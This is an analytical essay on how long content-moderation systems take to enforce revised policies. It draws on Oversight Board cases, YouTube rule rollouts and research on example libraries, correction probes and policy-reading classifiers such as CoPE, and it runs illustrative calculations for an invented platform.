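Rerunning the model on the affected images corrects only the labels it gave directly. Copying doubled the number of violations, so about half of the violation labels were copies, and the system would also have to repeat the copying. That is simpler if the system stores each label with its policy version, because it can then treat labels from an older version as missing.

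### Matching banks that kept enforcing a wrong decision

Meta's Media Matching Service banks are a similar store for images and video. They hold hashes, short strings of data computed from each file, and act automatically on uploads that match. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, has examined cases in which a bank enforced a decision that Meta later withdrew. Those entries were wrong from the start, but an entry made stale by a policy revision would affect users in the same way.

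The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing of police officers beating a person on the ground, which a Facebook user posted in September 2020. Meta removed it 16 months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy. Other users also appealed over the cartoon, and 210 of 215 appeals succeeded, yet the image stayed in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta removed the image from the bank only after the Board chose the case.

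Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. That rule is meant to catch mistaken entries, but it would not catch an entry that was correct when approved and became wrong after a policy revision. A platform would have to search its banks again each time it narrowed a policy.

Stages can also reach different decisions about the same file, as in the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022). A user's video of the aftermath matched a bank for graphic content and was sent to a classifier, which allowed it behind a warning screen. Three days after the attack, Meta added a nearly identical video to another bank, which removes every match immediately. A scan of existing posts then found the user's video and removed it, overriding the classifier's decision.

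After the Board took the case, Meta decided that the banked video broke no rule and removed it from the bank. It still kept the user's post down because of the hashtags in the caption, until a majority of the Board overturned that decision. Three users had reported the post before its removal, but Meta had mistakenly put the reports in a low-priority queue and closed them without review. Reports are one of the few ways to find banned content that automated stages have missed, so closing them without review would also hide a ban that wasn't working.

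According to Meta's reply to the Colombian decision, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, operators can set a bank to check only new uploads or existing posts as well. After a new ban, checking only new uploads would leave older copies in place. After an exemption, deleting an entry from the bank stops further removals, but the platform still has to restore the posts it has already taken down.

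The reply also describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which some teams were adopting. It suspends a cluster of matched content after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can check it again. This should work well after an exemption, because users whose permitted posts disappear will appeal. It would not help after a new ban, because no one appeals when a forbidden post stays up. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of permitted images to protect them from mistaken removal, and these could go on protecting images that the new policy forbids.

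Meta said it would work towards a review deadline for every bank, though the deadlines would not all be the same. It declined the Board's request to publish error rates by policy, arguing that later stages may correct a bank's mistakes, so separate figures could mislead. That argument may hold for banks that pass content to another stage, but the Colombian bank removed matches directly, and most of the corrections came only after users appealed.

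### Reviewers and notices that follow the old text

Human reviewers are often the last stage of a cascade, and they too can work from an outdated version of the policy. In 2017 Facebook wrote internal guidance that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous, but it failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* (2021) reports that reviewers worked without the exemption for three years, and that in 2021 one of them removed an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

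Facebook discovered the omission only because the user appealed to the Board. It said it had no technically feasible way to count the posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. Skew can thus begin without any policy revision, when a platform loses some of its guidance while moving it from one system to another.

Reviewers' decisions can also train classifiers, so the Board recommended that Facebook exclude training data affected by the missing exemption. Meta declined in its *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*. It explained that its automated systems learn from reviewers' answers to a series of guiding questions. According to the company, the lost guidance on the exemption belonged to a separate set of explanations and examples, so no training data came directly from it.

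This answer isn't fully convincing. A reviewer who didn't know about the exemption would presumably answer the guiding questions in a way that led to removal. Meta says those answers become training data, so the error could reach the classifier even though the guidance was never part of the questions. Meta did not publish a test that would settle this, such as a comparison of its classifiers' verdicts on posts about prison conditions and on similar posts.

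For planned changes, Meta says it spends two weeks training reviewers before publishing and enforcing the new rule. Reviewers who handle appeals especially need the current text, because the safeguards on matching banks depend on their decisions. Suppose the old first stage wrongly removes 1,630 newly exempt posts a day and users appeal 5% of the removals. Reviewers with the new text would restore nearly all of the 82 appealed posts, and the high success rate would raise an alarm. If the reviewers still had the old text, they would reject most of the appeals, and the low success rate would make the system appear to be working.

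User notices can also be out of date. In the Öcalan case, Facebook notified the user that it couldn't review the decision because the pandemic had reduced its capacity, but a second moderator did review it. A policy revision can cause more such errors. If the platform inserts a new rule 3 and renumbers the rest, an old classifier's output for category 4 may trigger a notice that cites the wrong rule. And if a classifier trained on the old policy removes a post but the notice quotes the current policy, the quoted text may permit the post.

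## How long the change takes to reach enforcement

The propagation lag is the time between when a platform adopts a revised policy text and when every stage of its system enforces it. Until the platform replaces its old classifier, the cascade keeps missing most posts of a newly banned kind, so every day of delay adds to the harm. Outsiders can rarely work out the lag from a platform's announcements, which usually give a single date.

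### Four dates in a policy change

At t₁ the platform adopts the final text, and at t₂ it publishes it. At t₃ engineers give the text to the labeler in live use, and at t₄ the last small classifier trained under the old policy leaves service. If human reviewers and stored decisions have caught up by then, the propagation lag is

t₄ − t₁.

Users can observe only the part of the lag after publication, t₄ − t₂. A platform that prepares a rule for months before announcing it can have a long lag that looks short to users.

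A platform can publish a policy change before or after it starts enforcing it. In October 2025, YouTube announced in its public log of policy changes that from 20 October it would enforce a ban on claims that nicotine is not addictive. It changed its rules on eating disorders on 18 April 2023 but did not log the change until May.

The last date can also vary by region. In January 2025 YouTube announced stricter enforcement against misleading titles and thumbnails, starting in India and reaching more countries over the following months. Similarly, a platform with a separate classifier for each language completes a revision only when it has replaced all of them.

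### What determines the length of each step

Take again the invented platform's ban on a kind of post that users publish 2,000 times a day. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Days | What mainly determines the time |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the gold set and check the labeler against it | 2 | Expert review |
| Relabel the stored items | 0.5 | Amount of data and computing power |
| Retrain the classifier | 1 | Amount of data and computing power |
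| Shadow run | 3 | Waiting for enough relevant posts, then expert review |
| Gradual release | 3 | Waiting for faults to appear |
| Total | 9.5 | |

Relabelling *N* items on *m* graphics cards, each handling *v* items a second, takes N / (m × v) seconds. Four cards would therefore relabel the platform's training set in about 10 hours, instead of the 41 estimated earlier. More hardware can also shorten training, or let the team try several versions of the classifier at once.

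In a shadow run, the new classifier scores live traffic, and the platform records its verdicts without acting on them. More hardware can't shorten the run, because the platform has to wait for users to post. Three days bring in 6,000 newly banned posts, which is enough to compare escalation rates reliably. If the ban covered only 20 posts a day, three days would bring in 60. A first stage that escalates 95% of them would miss about three, and one that escalates 90% would miss about six. With numbers this small, chance alone could explain the difference. The gradual release also takes time by design, since moving traffic over in stages limits how many posts a fault can affect.

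If the experts revise the gold set while the policy text is still a draft, the lag falls to 7.5 days, though they may have to repeat some of the work if the wording changes. The platform can also start relabelling before the gold-set check is complete, but it may have to discard the labels.

### The cost of a 9.5-day lag

With the new text in the labeler and the old classifier in front of it, the cascade catches 13.5% of newly banned posts, as in the earlier example. It misses 1,730 a day, or about 16,400 over 9.5 days. The retrained system would catch 85.5% and miss about 2,800 in the same period. In general, the number of posts missed because of the lag is

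T × n × (R₂ − R₁),

where *T* is the lag in days, *n* is the number of newly banned posts a day, and *R₁* and *R₂* are the cascade's recall on them before and after the replacement. Here it is 9.5 × 2,000 × 0.72, or about 13,700.

This estimate assumes that the labeler has the new text from the first day and that the old classifier handles all traffic until the last day. If the platform waits two days for the gold-set check before it updates the labeler, it misses up to 540 more posts. If the new classifier handles half the traffic on average during the gradual release, the platform misses about 2,160 fewer posts.

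Faster labelling would barely change the total lag. If relabelling took no time, the lag would fall from 9.5 days to 9, and the platform would catch about 720 more posts. Cutting one day from the shadow run would catch twice as many additional posts but leave less evidence about the new classifier.

Labelling is fast here only because a model does it. Relabelling the training set by hand, estimated earlier at 5,000 hours, would take ten people 62.5 eight-hour working days, so the whole change would take more than ten weeks. Replacing human annotators with a model removes most of that time, but making the model faster would help very little.

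The two days for expert review could easily be too few. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper by Meta researchers, gives typical times for collecting expert labels. Policy makers label a few hundred examples, then train expert reviewers, which takes about two months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and each round of feedback and correction adds several weeks.

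Suppose the invented platform already has trained experts but needs 300 new labels for its gold set. If the experts label 300 posts a week and then spend three weeks on one round of corrections, the first step would take 28 days and the whole change 35.5 days. The cascade would miss about 61,400 newly banned posts in that time. The Meta timings are for collecting thousands of labels to train a model, so a narrow revision should need less work, but the timings still suggest that expert review could easily be the longest step.

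Pinterest has automated much of the checking. Tian and colleagues describe a system that tests the labelers in use as soon as specialists publish a new version of the gold set, though the specialists still have to label the items first. They also note that engineers can change a language model's behaviour in seconds by editing its prompt, while retraining a global workforce of reviewers is slow and costly.

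### What developers' claims of speed measure

OpenAI's 2023 "months to hours" claim covers the work before t₁ and part of the work before t₃, but not the retraining of a small classifier. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the news site Semafor that the "content policy development process" had shrunk to hours and that a company would not need to recruit a large group of moderators.

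OpenAI said in 2025 that updating Safety Reasoner takes less time than retraining a classifier, which could mean minutes or several days. The statement also doesn't cover how long a new policy takes to reach the small classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner.

Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti founded Zentropi to sell a labelling service built on their CoPE model. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes spending an hour making a labeler that detects requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, with 30 minutes on a first solid draft and 30 on difficult cases. The labeler did well on real examples from the social network X, but Willner had not tested it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there.

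The hour does not include the search for examples, which Willner says took longer than drafting the policy. He also chose a favourable case. He describes the wording of such requests as distinctive and the policy as unambiguous. A new exemption for satire would probably need more discussion and testing. Willner expects writing clear policies to become the bottleneck, which is consistent with the calculation above.

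Chakrabarti and colleagues write in the CoPE paper that policy used to change faster than machine-learning systems could be updated, but that this no longer has to be so. This is plausible where the labeler reads every post itself, because there is no distilled classifier to replace. Willner says CoPE responds in under 0.2 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At 0.2 seconds each, 1,000,000 posts would take about 56 hours to process, so three cards could handle the invented platform's average traffic, though not necessarily its peaks. A service with a thousand times the traffic would need more than 2,300 cards and might prefer to keep a smaller classifier as a first stage.

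Other companies build classifiers from descriptions instead of large sets of new labels, as Google does in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024). OpenAI and Zentropi are describing systems they built, and Zentropi sells access to its own. None of these accounts includes an independent measurement of how long it takes to replace the last distilled classifier after a policy text is adopted.

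### Meta's few-shot learner

Before policy-reading models were common, Meta had tried to shorten the lag. Its *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) says that collecting and labelling the thousands or even millions of examples for a new classifier typically took several months. The company's Few-Shot Learner could adapt to a new type of harmful content "within weeks instead of months".

Meta trained the model in three stages, first on billions of examples of general language, then on content that Meta had labelled over the years as violating or borderline, and finally on condensed explanations of new policies. To test whether a label fits a post, the system turns the label into a sentence such as "This is hate speech" and judges whether the post supports it. Engineers could give it only a description of the policy, add fewer than 50 examples, or fine-tune it on a small number of labelled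 posts.

One trial covered misleading posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination, such as one asking whether a vaccine was a "DNA changer". In another, the model improved an existing classifier for posts that come close to inciting violence. Meta reported that users saw harmful content less often after the release than before, but it gave no figure. It also reported that the model beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average and by up to 55%, but these figures measure accuracy rather than speed.

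Meta acknowledged that AI was still far from understanding dozens of pages of policy and immediately knowing how to enforce them. Today's labelers come much closer, but testing still takes time. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes several phases of tests that compare a new system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Meta deploys the system only if it consistently outperforms existing methods. The company expects its new systems to respond faster to events but does not say how long the tests take.

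### How YouTube introduces new rules

YouTube has been unusually open about the delay. In June 2019 it banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* said enforcement would begin that day but coverage would expand over the next several months. In September, YouTube repeated that enforcement of a new policy can take months to ramp up, and said its automated detection would improve as reviewers removed more videos under the new rule.

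The delay matters because automated systems were the first to flag over 87% of the 9 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2019. Until those systems are trained on a new rule, the company has to rely much more on user reports and other ways of finding violations. With a policy-reading labeler, a platform could now relabel stored videos immediately instead of waiting for reviewers to label enough examples.

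By late 2022, YouTube was doing much of the work before publishing a policy, according to *On policy development at YouTube*. Its most experienced moderators try out the enforcement guidelines first, followed by hundreds of others. The company revises the guidelines until the larger group applies them accurately, which can take a few months. It then uses the findings to train its models, tests them and launches the policy.

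Senior executives appear to approve the policy before this testing starts. If so, the change can still take months to reach enforcement, but users see only the part of the delay that comes after launch. YouTube says it continues to refine its guidelines in the months after launch.

### What tests from outside can show

In June 2024 YouTube restricted videos of homemade and automatic guns to adults. Fortune (2024) reported the change on 6 June, 12 days before it took effect. On 7 August, 50 days after the rule took effect, researchers created an account for a fictional 14-year-old and searched for terms such as "glock" and "silencer". The Tech Transparency Project's *Spot Check* reports that the account could open many videos that the new rule covered, including one with 37 million views. An age restriction blocked the researchers only once.

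The same group had found a similar problem in 2020, when YouTube banned false claims that widespread fraud had changed the result of the US presidential election. The rule applied to videos uploaded on or after 9 December, the day YouTube announced it. More than a week later, the Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Still Awash in False Voter Fraud Claims* listed new videos that broke the rule, including one that had gained 96,000 views in five days.

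Tests like these show that violations remained, but not whether YouTube's systems were still catching up with the policy change or had caught up and still missed some violations. Even with its retrained classifier, the invented platform misses 290 newly banned posts a day, so after 50 days anyone who searched for them could find thousands. To measure the lag, researchers would need to sample content repeatedly and see when the share of violations stopped falling.

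Everytown for Gun Safety's *Changing the Channel* (2025) comes closer to this. The group, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, checked more than 78,000 videos from about 500 gun-related channels for links to shops selling firearms or banned accessories. YouTube had prohibited such links since at least 2018 but began enforcing the rule seriously only in the summer of 2024. The channels posted an average of five videos a day with such links before August 2024, and nearly a third fewer from then until the end of the year.

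The decline may have been larger, because Everytown began collecting videos in September 2024 and missed any that had already disappeared. But monthly numbers had peaked in April, before the renewed enforcement, so other causes may have contributed. Retraining time probably doesn't explain the violations that remained, because ten retailers accounted for more than 80% of the offending videos, and YouTube could have found most of them with a short list of web addresses.

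### Whether a later start date removes the lag

A platform can postpone the official start of a rule until its classifier is ready. Nobody can then accuse it of failing to enforce a rule in effect, but users still see the content. If the invented platform allowed all posts the new rule would ban for 9.5 days, 19,000 would stay up, compared with about 16,400 if it updated the labeler immediately. It could search for those posts later, but many people would already have seen them.

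The delay also gives reviewers time to learn the rule and creators time to change their behaviour. When Everytown rechecked 138 of the offending videos, creators had edited 15 to remove the prohibited links. Waiting also avoids penalising the few users whose posts the old first stage happens to escalate while thousands of similar posts stay up. These benefits matter less for an exemption, because users don't need advance warning that the platform will stop removing their posts.

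YouTube sometimes starts removing videos under a new rule before it penalizes the channels that post them. Under the 2020 election rule, it removed offending videos immediately but planned to wait until after the inauguration on 20 January to issue strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel. Engadget's *YouTube will temporarily ban accounts for posting election fraud videos* (2021) describes such grace periods as usual when YouTube changes its policies.

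The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 changed that plan. YouTube removed a video by President Trump that day without issuing a strike, because the grace period still applied (Fortune, 2021). The next day it ended the grace period, though not retroactively (Tubefilter, 2021). YouTube could do this overnight because it changed only the penalty for a violation, so its classifiers didn't need retraining. If an emergency calls for a new ban, a platform can introduce it just as quickly, but it will have to begin enforcement with classifiers trained on the old policy.

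A law can also set a date that the platform can't postpone. In September 2025 YouTube announced how it would apply a new European Union regulation on political advertising. From 10 October, creators had to disclose paid political promotions, which YouTube would then make unavailable to users in the EU. Users could report undisclosed promotions for Google to review. Disclosure and reporting can start on a fixed date without a retrained classifier, but they depend on honest creators and on users who notice violations.

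## Changing the rules without retraining the small classifier

A platform that doesn't want to wait for a retrained classifier can represent the policy as a library of labelled examples and edit the library, train a small add-on that corrects the old classifier's decisions, or use a compact model that takes the policy text as input. The library and the add-on still need new labels, while the compact model takes more compute to run on every post.

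### Editing a library of examples

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta researchers built to screen prompts sent to generative AI. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant stored material along with each input. Here the stored material is a library of example prompts, each with a label, a short explanation and an embedding. For each new prompt, the system finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. It passes these four examples and the new prompt to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which returns a probability that the new prompt is unsafe.

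To ban something new, a team adds examples marked as unsafe to the classifier's library. Chen and colleagues say this takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the system indexes the library, while retraining takes several days to weeks. They tested the classifier on a collection of prompts unlike its training data, and its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229, where 1 is perfect. Adding 1,691 outside examples, some of them from the same collection, raised it to 0.791 without retraining.

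Exemptions worked much less well. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library, removed the explanations and repeated an earlier test. A classifier that followed the library completely would have reversed almost all its verdicts, but this one changed its verdict on 99.49% of the safe prompts and only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, Llama 3. Reversing the whole library is more extreme than any real exemption, since the model has to approve everything it has learned to reject. Still, if a platform used this system to start permitting quoted slurs, the system would probably keep flagging many of them.

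*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar system built by Google's advertising team can enforce new patterns of violation in "O(1) days", meaning a roughly constant number of days. That may be more realistic than Meta's minutes to hours, because somebody has to find and check the examples before the system can index them. The paper also covers new violations but not exemptions.

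### How CaseLaw reaches a verdict

CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues developed at Xiaohongshu, makes its final decision without a language model. An extraction model called NoteCap condenses each post, including its images, video and audio, into a structured record. The record contains six to eight suspicious passages copied word for word, a summary of the main claim in about 150 to 200 words, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression, such as a complaint. An encoder then turns the record into a vector. The team trained NoteCap once, on 100,000 annotated posts, and neither NoteCap nor the encoder changes when the policy does.

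The library holds past posts in the same form, each with a label, a written rationale and its own similarity threshold. For a new post *x*, the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases and keeps those that are similar enough:

V(x) = {i among the 16 nearest : cos(z_x, z_i) ≥ τ_i},

where *z* is a vector, cos measures the similarity of two vectors and *τ_i* is the threshold of case *i*. Each case in V(x) counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. Average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer. The team sets each threshold on separate validation data, weighing missed violations against false alarms. Cases whose risk is only implicit get higher thresholds, so they count only towards very similar posts.

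After a policy revision, moderators find cases that may need new labels by running the same keyword and similarity searches that a platform would use on its training data, then change the labels where necessary. The vectors stay valid because they represent the content, not the policy.

Suppose a user quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and 12 of the 16 nearest cases reach their thresholds. Eight of the 12 are marked as violations and four as permitted, so the post counts as a violation. If the platform then exempts such quotations, moderators have to relabel at least three of the eight before the permitted cases outnumber the violations. If they find only one to relabel, the vote is still 7 to 5 for a violation. Missing cases that need relabeling therefore does the same kind of harm here as in a training set.

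Because the verdict comes from a vote count, relabelled cases affect it equally directly whether the new rule exempts content or bans it. In Class-RAG, the language model can overrule the examples it receives. The extraction is also stable, with NoteCap's records leading to the same five nearest cases for every post over five runs. When Lu and colleagues used three general-purpose models for the extraction instead, the five nearest cases changed for 7.6% to 22.6% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe.

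### The test with four new exemptions

To test CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women. Twenty expert moderators graded them as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. The team then added four exemptions to the policy, for emotions without hostility (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views on relations between the sexes, legal and safety education, and factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The scores below are averages over the four risk levels, with each level counting equally.

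| Method | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, but the size of its decline suggests that they may not have. Suppose a model is right on 76.6% of posts and stays unchanged when 20% of the correct labels change. If it was equally accurate on the relabelled posts and the rest, it is still right on 0.80 × 76.6% = 61.3% of all posts. Some of its old mistakes on the relabelled posts, at most 0.20 × 23.4% = 4.7% of all posts, may now be correct. Its new score would then be between 61.3% and 66.0%, a range that includes the reported recall of 65.6%. This check is rough because average recall over four levels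 is not quite the share of correct labels. Class-RAG's recall fits the same pattern. Its library was editable, but Lu and colleagues don't say whether they edited it.

CaseLaw received the revised labels, which is how it adapts, but the fine-tuned model wasn't retrained on them, so the experiment can't show that retraining fails. A fairer comparison would retrain the fine-tuned model on the 40,000 training posts with their new labels. The retrained model might do as well as CaseLaw.

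The experiment also doesn't test the hardest part of a real revision, which is finding the affected cases. Lu and colleagues describe how to search for them but don't measure how many the search finds. CaseLaw's averages also don't show that its recall fell from 90.1% to 83.8% on high-risk posts, where mistakes matter most, while rising on mid-risk posts.

### What the library has to contain

CaseLaw needs a large and varied library. Its average F1 rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. When three-quarters of the 40,000 cases had near-duplicates in the library, average F1 fell to 69.5%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, average F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall on the worst-performing label dropped to 51.4%.

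The invented platform couldn't use its training set unchanged as a library, because that set has nine permitted items for every violation. An exemption that turns 10,000 of the 50,000 violations into permitted items would raise the ratio to 11.5 to 1. A smaller library with equal numbers of violations and permitted items would work better. After any large revision, the platform would need to rebalance the library, and it might also have to adjust some thresholds, because the team chose them to suit the old labels.

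Lu and colleagues report neither the speed of their system nor its cost per post. NoteCap has to write a record of a few hundred words for every post, and the encoder has 8 billion parameters, so CaseLaw must need far more computing than a distilled classifier. Skipping the extraction isn't a good option, because precision on safe posts fell from 85.6% with NoteCap to 66.0% when the encoder received the raw content, on a balanced set of 2,000 posts. The records don't depend on the policy, so a platform can partly offset the extra computing by storing them and applying a revised library to old posts without extracting anything again.

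### Correcting the old classifier's verdicts

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train two small probes to estimate when its verdict is wrong. For each item, the classifier computes an internal state, a list of several thousand numbers called *Z*, and derives its verdict from *Z*. The classifiers they study are language models first trained on general text, so *Z* may hold information that doesn't affect the old verdict but matters under a new policy.

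Each probe is a logistic regression. For a verdict *y*, it estimates

P(wrong | Z, y) = σ(w_y · Z + b_y),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *w_y* and *b_y* are learned from items labelled under the desired policy. A further step calibrates the result, so that about 30% of the verdicts given a score of 0.3 really are wrong. If the calibrated probability exceeds 0.5, the system flips the verdict.

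"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes produced more correct verdicts than a single shared probe in all 60 of Sandoval and Topcu's comparisons.

The tests of the method covered three classifiers that check conversations with AI assistants and two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, applied the desired policy to supply the reference labels. Agreement with those labels rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. The largest gain was for a classifier called Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 78.7% to 92.0%. Across the six combinations, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the violations that the classifier had missed.

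The correction sometimes produced more false alarms. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of safe items that Beaver blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8% after correction. WildGuard's share on the same data fell from 12.0% to 6.7%, so the probes can also make a classifier more lenient.

### The added-clause test

The experiment closest to a policy revision used a rule that two of the classifiers, Beaver and Llama-Guard-3, had never learned. Under this rule, an assistant violates the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even when its answer contains nothing explicitly harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers' recall on such cases was about 12 points below their recall on the rules they had learned. With the probes, recall on these cases came within 1.8 points of recall on the learned rules. Recall also rose on WildGuardMix, but a gap remained.

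Most of this improvement wasn't specific to the new rule. Sandoval and Topcu compared the share of missed violations that the probes caught under the new rule with the share under the old ones. For Beaver, the two shares were about equal, and the new rule gained more only because Beaver had missed more violations of it. For Llama-Guard-3, the share was about 7 points higher under the new rule on PKU-SafeRLHF, but this difference did not reappear on WildGuardMix. The probes thus caught missed violations of every kind, including the new one. That is useful to a platform, but it is weaker evidence that a probe can learn one particular rule than the narrowed gap suggests. The experiment also tested only a widening of the policy, so nobody knows how the method would handle a narrow exemption.

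Another doubt is that the same AI judge supplied the labels for both training and scoring the probes. Agreement with human labels still rose in four of the six combinations, but it fell in the other two, including a drop from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard on WildGuardMix. All the data was single exchanges in English.

### Whether the correction would work on a distilled classifier

The method requires access to the classifier's internal state, which a company that rents a classifier through an online service usually doesn't have. Sandoval and Topcu also tried probes that received only the classifier's confidence score. Llama-Guard-3's probe then caught 22% of missed violations on PKU-SafeRLHF, down from 70% with the internal state.

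A platform has full access to a classifier it distilled itself, but that classifier may be too small to retain enough information about content that its old policy treated as irrelevant. Llama-Guard-3 has 8 billion parameters and WildGuard has 7 billion. Sandoval and Topcu did not test a student with half a billion or fewer.

Rare violations present a further difficulty. A probe's probabilities depend on how common mistakes were in its calibration data. Suppose 10% of the "safe" verdicts in that data were wrong, while the invented platform's new ban makes only 0.2% of such verdicts wrong in live traffic. If the posts are otherwise similar, a verdict that the probe scores at 0.5 has odds of being wrong of

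(0.002 / 0.998) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of about 1.8%. A system that removed posts at that score would be mistaken about 98 times in 100. Recalibrating on the proportions found in live traffic would prevent those removals, but the probe would then flip far fewer verdicts and catch fewer violations. The correction is safer where a flip only sends the post to the labeler. At that score the platform would pay for about 56 calls to find each newly banned post, which it could probably afford.

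Sandoval and Topcu also used the probes to detect changes in traffic. They mixed new categories of harmful material into a stream of ordinary items at a steadily rising rate, and retrained the probes whenever an alarm went off. In 79 of 100 such episodes, new probes trained on at most 1,200 extra labels brought performance back to within a set tolerance of its earlier level. The other 21 would have required fine-tuning the classifier. These figures don't apply to a policy revision, because the simulation changed only the traffic, not the rules.

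### A compact model that takes the policy as input

CoPE goes further than the other systems because an operator can change its rules by editing the policy text. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on examples that each contained a policy, a text and the correct label under that policy. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they then removed single categories or definitions, which produced about 15 to 25 policies from each original.

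The same text therefore appears in the training data with opposite labels. A model that memorised which texts people usually find offensive would get many of these examples wrong, so a model has to use the policy to do well. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google, to answer with a single 0 or 1.

On texts and policy versions kept out of its training, CoPE's F1 ranged from 73% on harassment to 91% on hate speech. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 30% and 87% on the same two subjects. On Ethos, a public benchmark for hate speech, both scored 84%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results don't show how CoPE compares with current large ones.

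The scores also measure accuracy under each policy separately, not how often CoPE correctly changes its label when two policies disagree about the same text. Song and colleagues measured this for images. CoPE would probably do well on such a test because of how it was trained, but Chakrabarti and colleagues did not report one.

The training method requires policies so clear that independent readers almost always reach the same label. CoPE's developers left out rules that depend on facts outside the text or on the author's intentions. An exemption for quoting a slur to condemn it depends on intention, so a platform would probably have to base it on wording instead, for example by requiring an explicit statement of disapproval. The developers trained and tested CoPE only on English text.

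### CoPE's speed compared with a small classifier

Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE answers in under 0.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip. They also write that filtering content in real time requires an answer within 0.1 seconds, and their figure doesn't show that CoPE meets this limit. Minko and colleagues timed a small encoder without a policy text at 0.019 seconds and an 8-billion-parameter model at 0.051 seconds. A model of CoPE's size can therefore be fast enough in some setups, though a long policy would slow it down.

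The gap widens when a platform has many policies, because CoPE checks a post against one policy at a time, while a distilled classifier can score every category in a single pass. With ten policies, the 56 hours of computing estimated earlier for a day's posts on the invented platform would become about 556, which would require at least 24 chips running constantly. The distilled classifier would need about 5.3 hours, which one chip could handle. Traffic peaks would raise the number of chips needed in both cases.

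CoPE needs much less compute as the second stage of a cascade, where it checks only the posts that the first classifier escalates. Checking 25,000 escalated posts a day against ten policies would take about 14 hours on one chip. But the first stage would still be the old classifier, which would not escalate most of the newly banned posts to CoPE.

### What each method saves after a revision

| Method | What the platform changes | New labels | Computing for each post |
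|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | Examples in the library | Hundreds or more | A search and one pass through a large model |
| CaseLaw | Labels of affected cases | All affected cases | A written record, an embedding and a search |
| Regime-Conditional Verification | Two probes | Thousands in the published tests | The old classifier and a short calculation |
| CoPE | The policy text | Only the gold set | One pass through a 9-billion-parameter model per policy |
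| Retrained distilled classifier | Training labels and the classifier | All affected items | One pass through a small model |

Sandoval and Topcu's library and correction leave the classifier unchanged, but a policy revision would still require some relabelling. In each of their runs on PKU-SafeRLHF, the probes used about 13,000 labelled items for training and calibration. A revision would make some of those labels out of date, and the platform would have to find and correct them as it would in any other training set.

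The methods also save little time by themselves. Even CoPE, which removes both relabelling and retraining, would cut the lag in the earlier example only from 9.5 days to 8. Checks and gradual release take up the remaining 8 days, and they are meant to catch problems that an edited library or policy can still cause. The platform saves much more time when it can safely shorten these steps.

### Using a library as a temporary patch

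A platform can take that shortcut when its first stage only selects posts for the labeler. Suppose the invented platform collects a few hundred examples of newly banned content, compares every post with them, and sends close matches to the labeler along with the posts the old first stage selects. A bad example would waste calls to the labeler but couldn't take a post down on its own, so the platform could start using the examples as soon as the labeler has passed its gold-set check on day two.

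The old first stage escalates 15% of the newly banned posts. If the patch finds 60% of the others, the share that reaches the labeler is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.66.

The labeler recognises 90% of the posts it receives, so the cascade catches 1,188 of these posts a day instead of 270. Over the remaining 7.5 days, it catches about 6,900 more posts, roughly half of what the platform would otherwise miss because of the lag. The 60% is a guess, and it would be lower for a ban on something people express in many different ways. Comparing every post with the examples also requires an embedding model, though a small one may be enough to select candidates.

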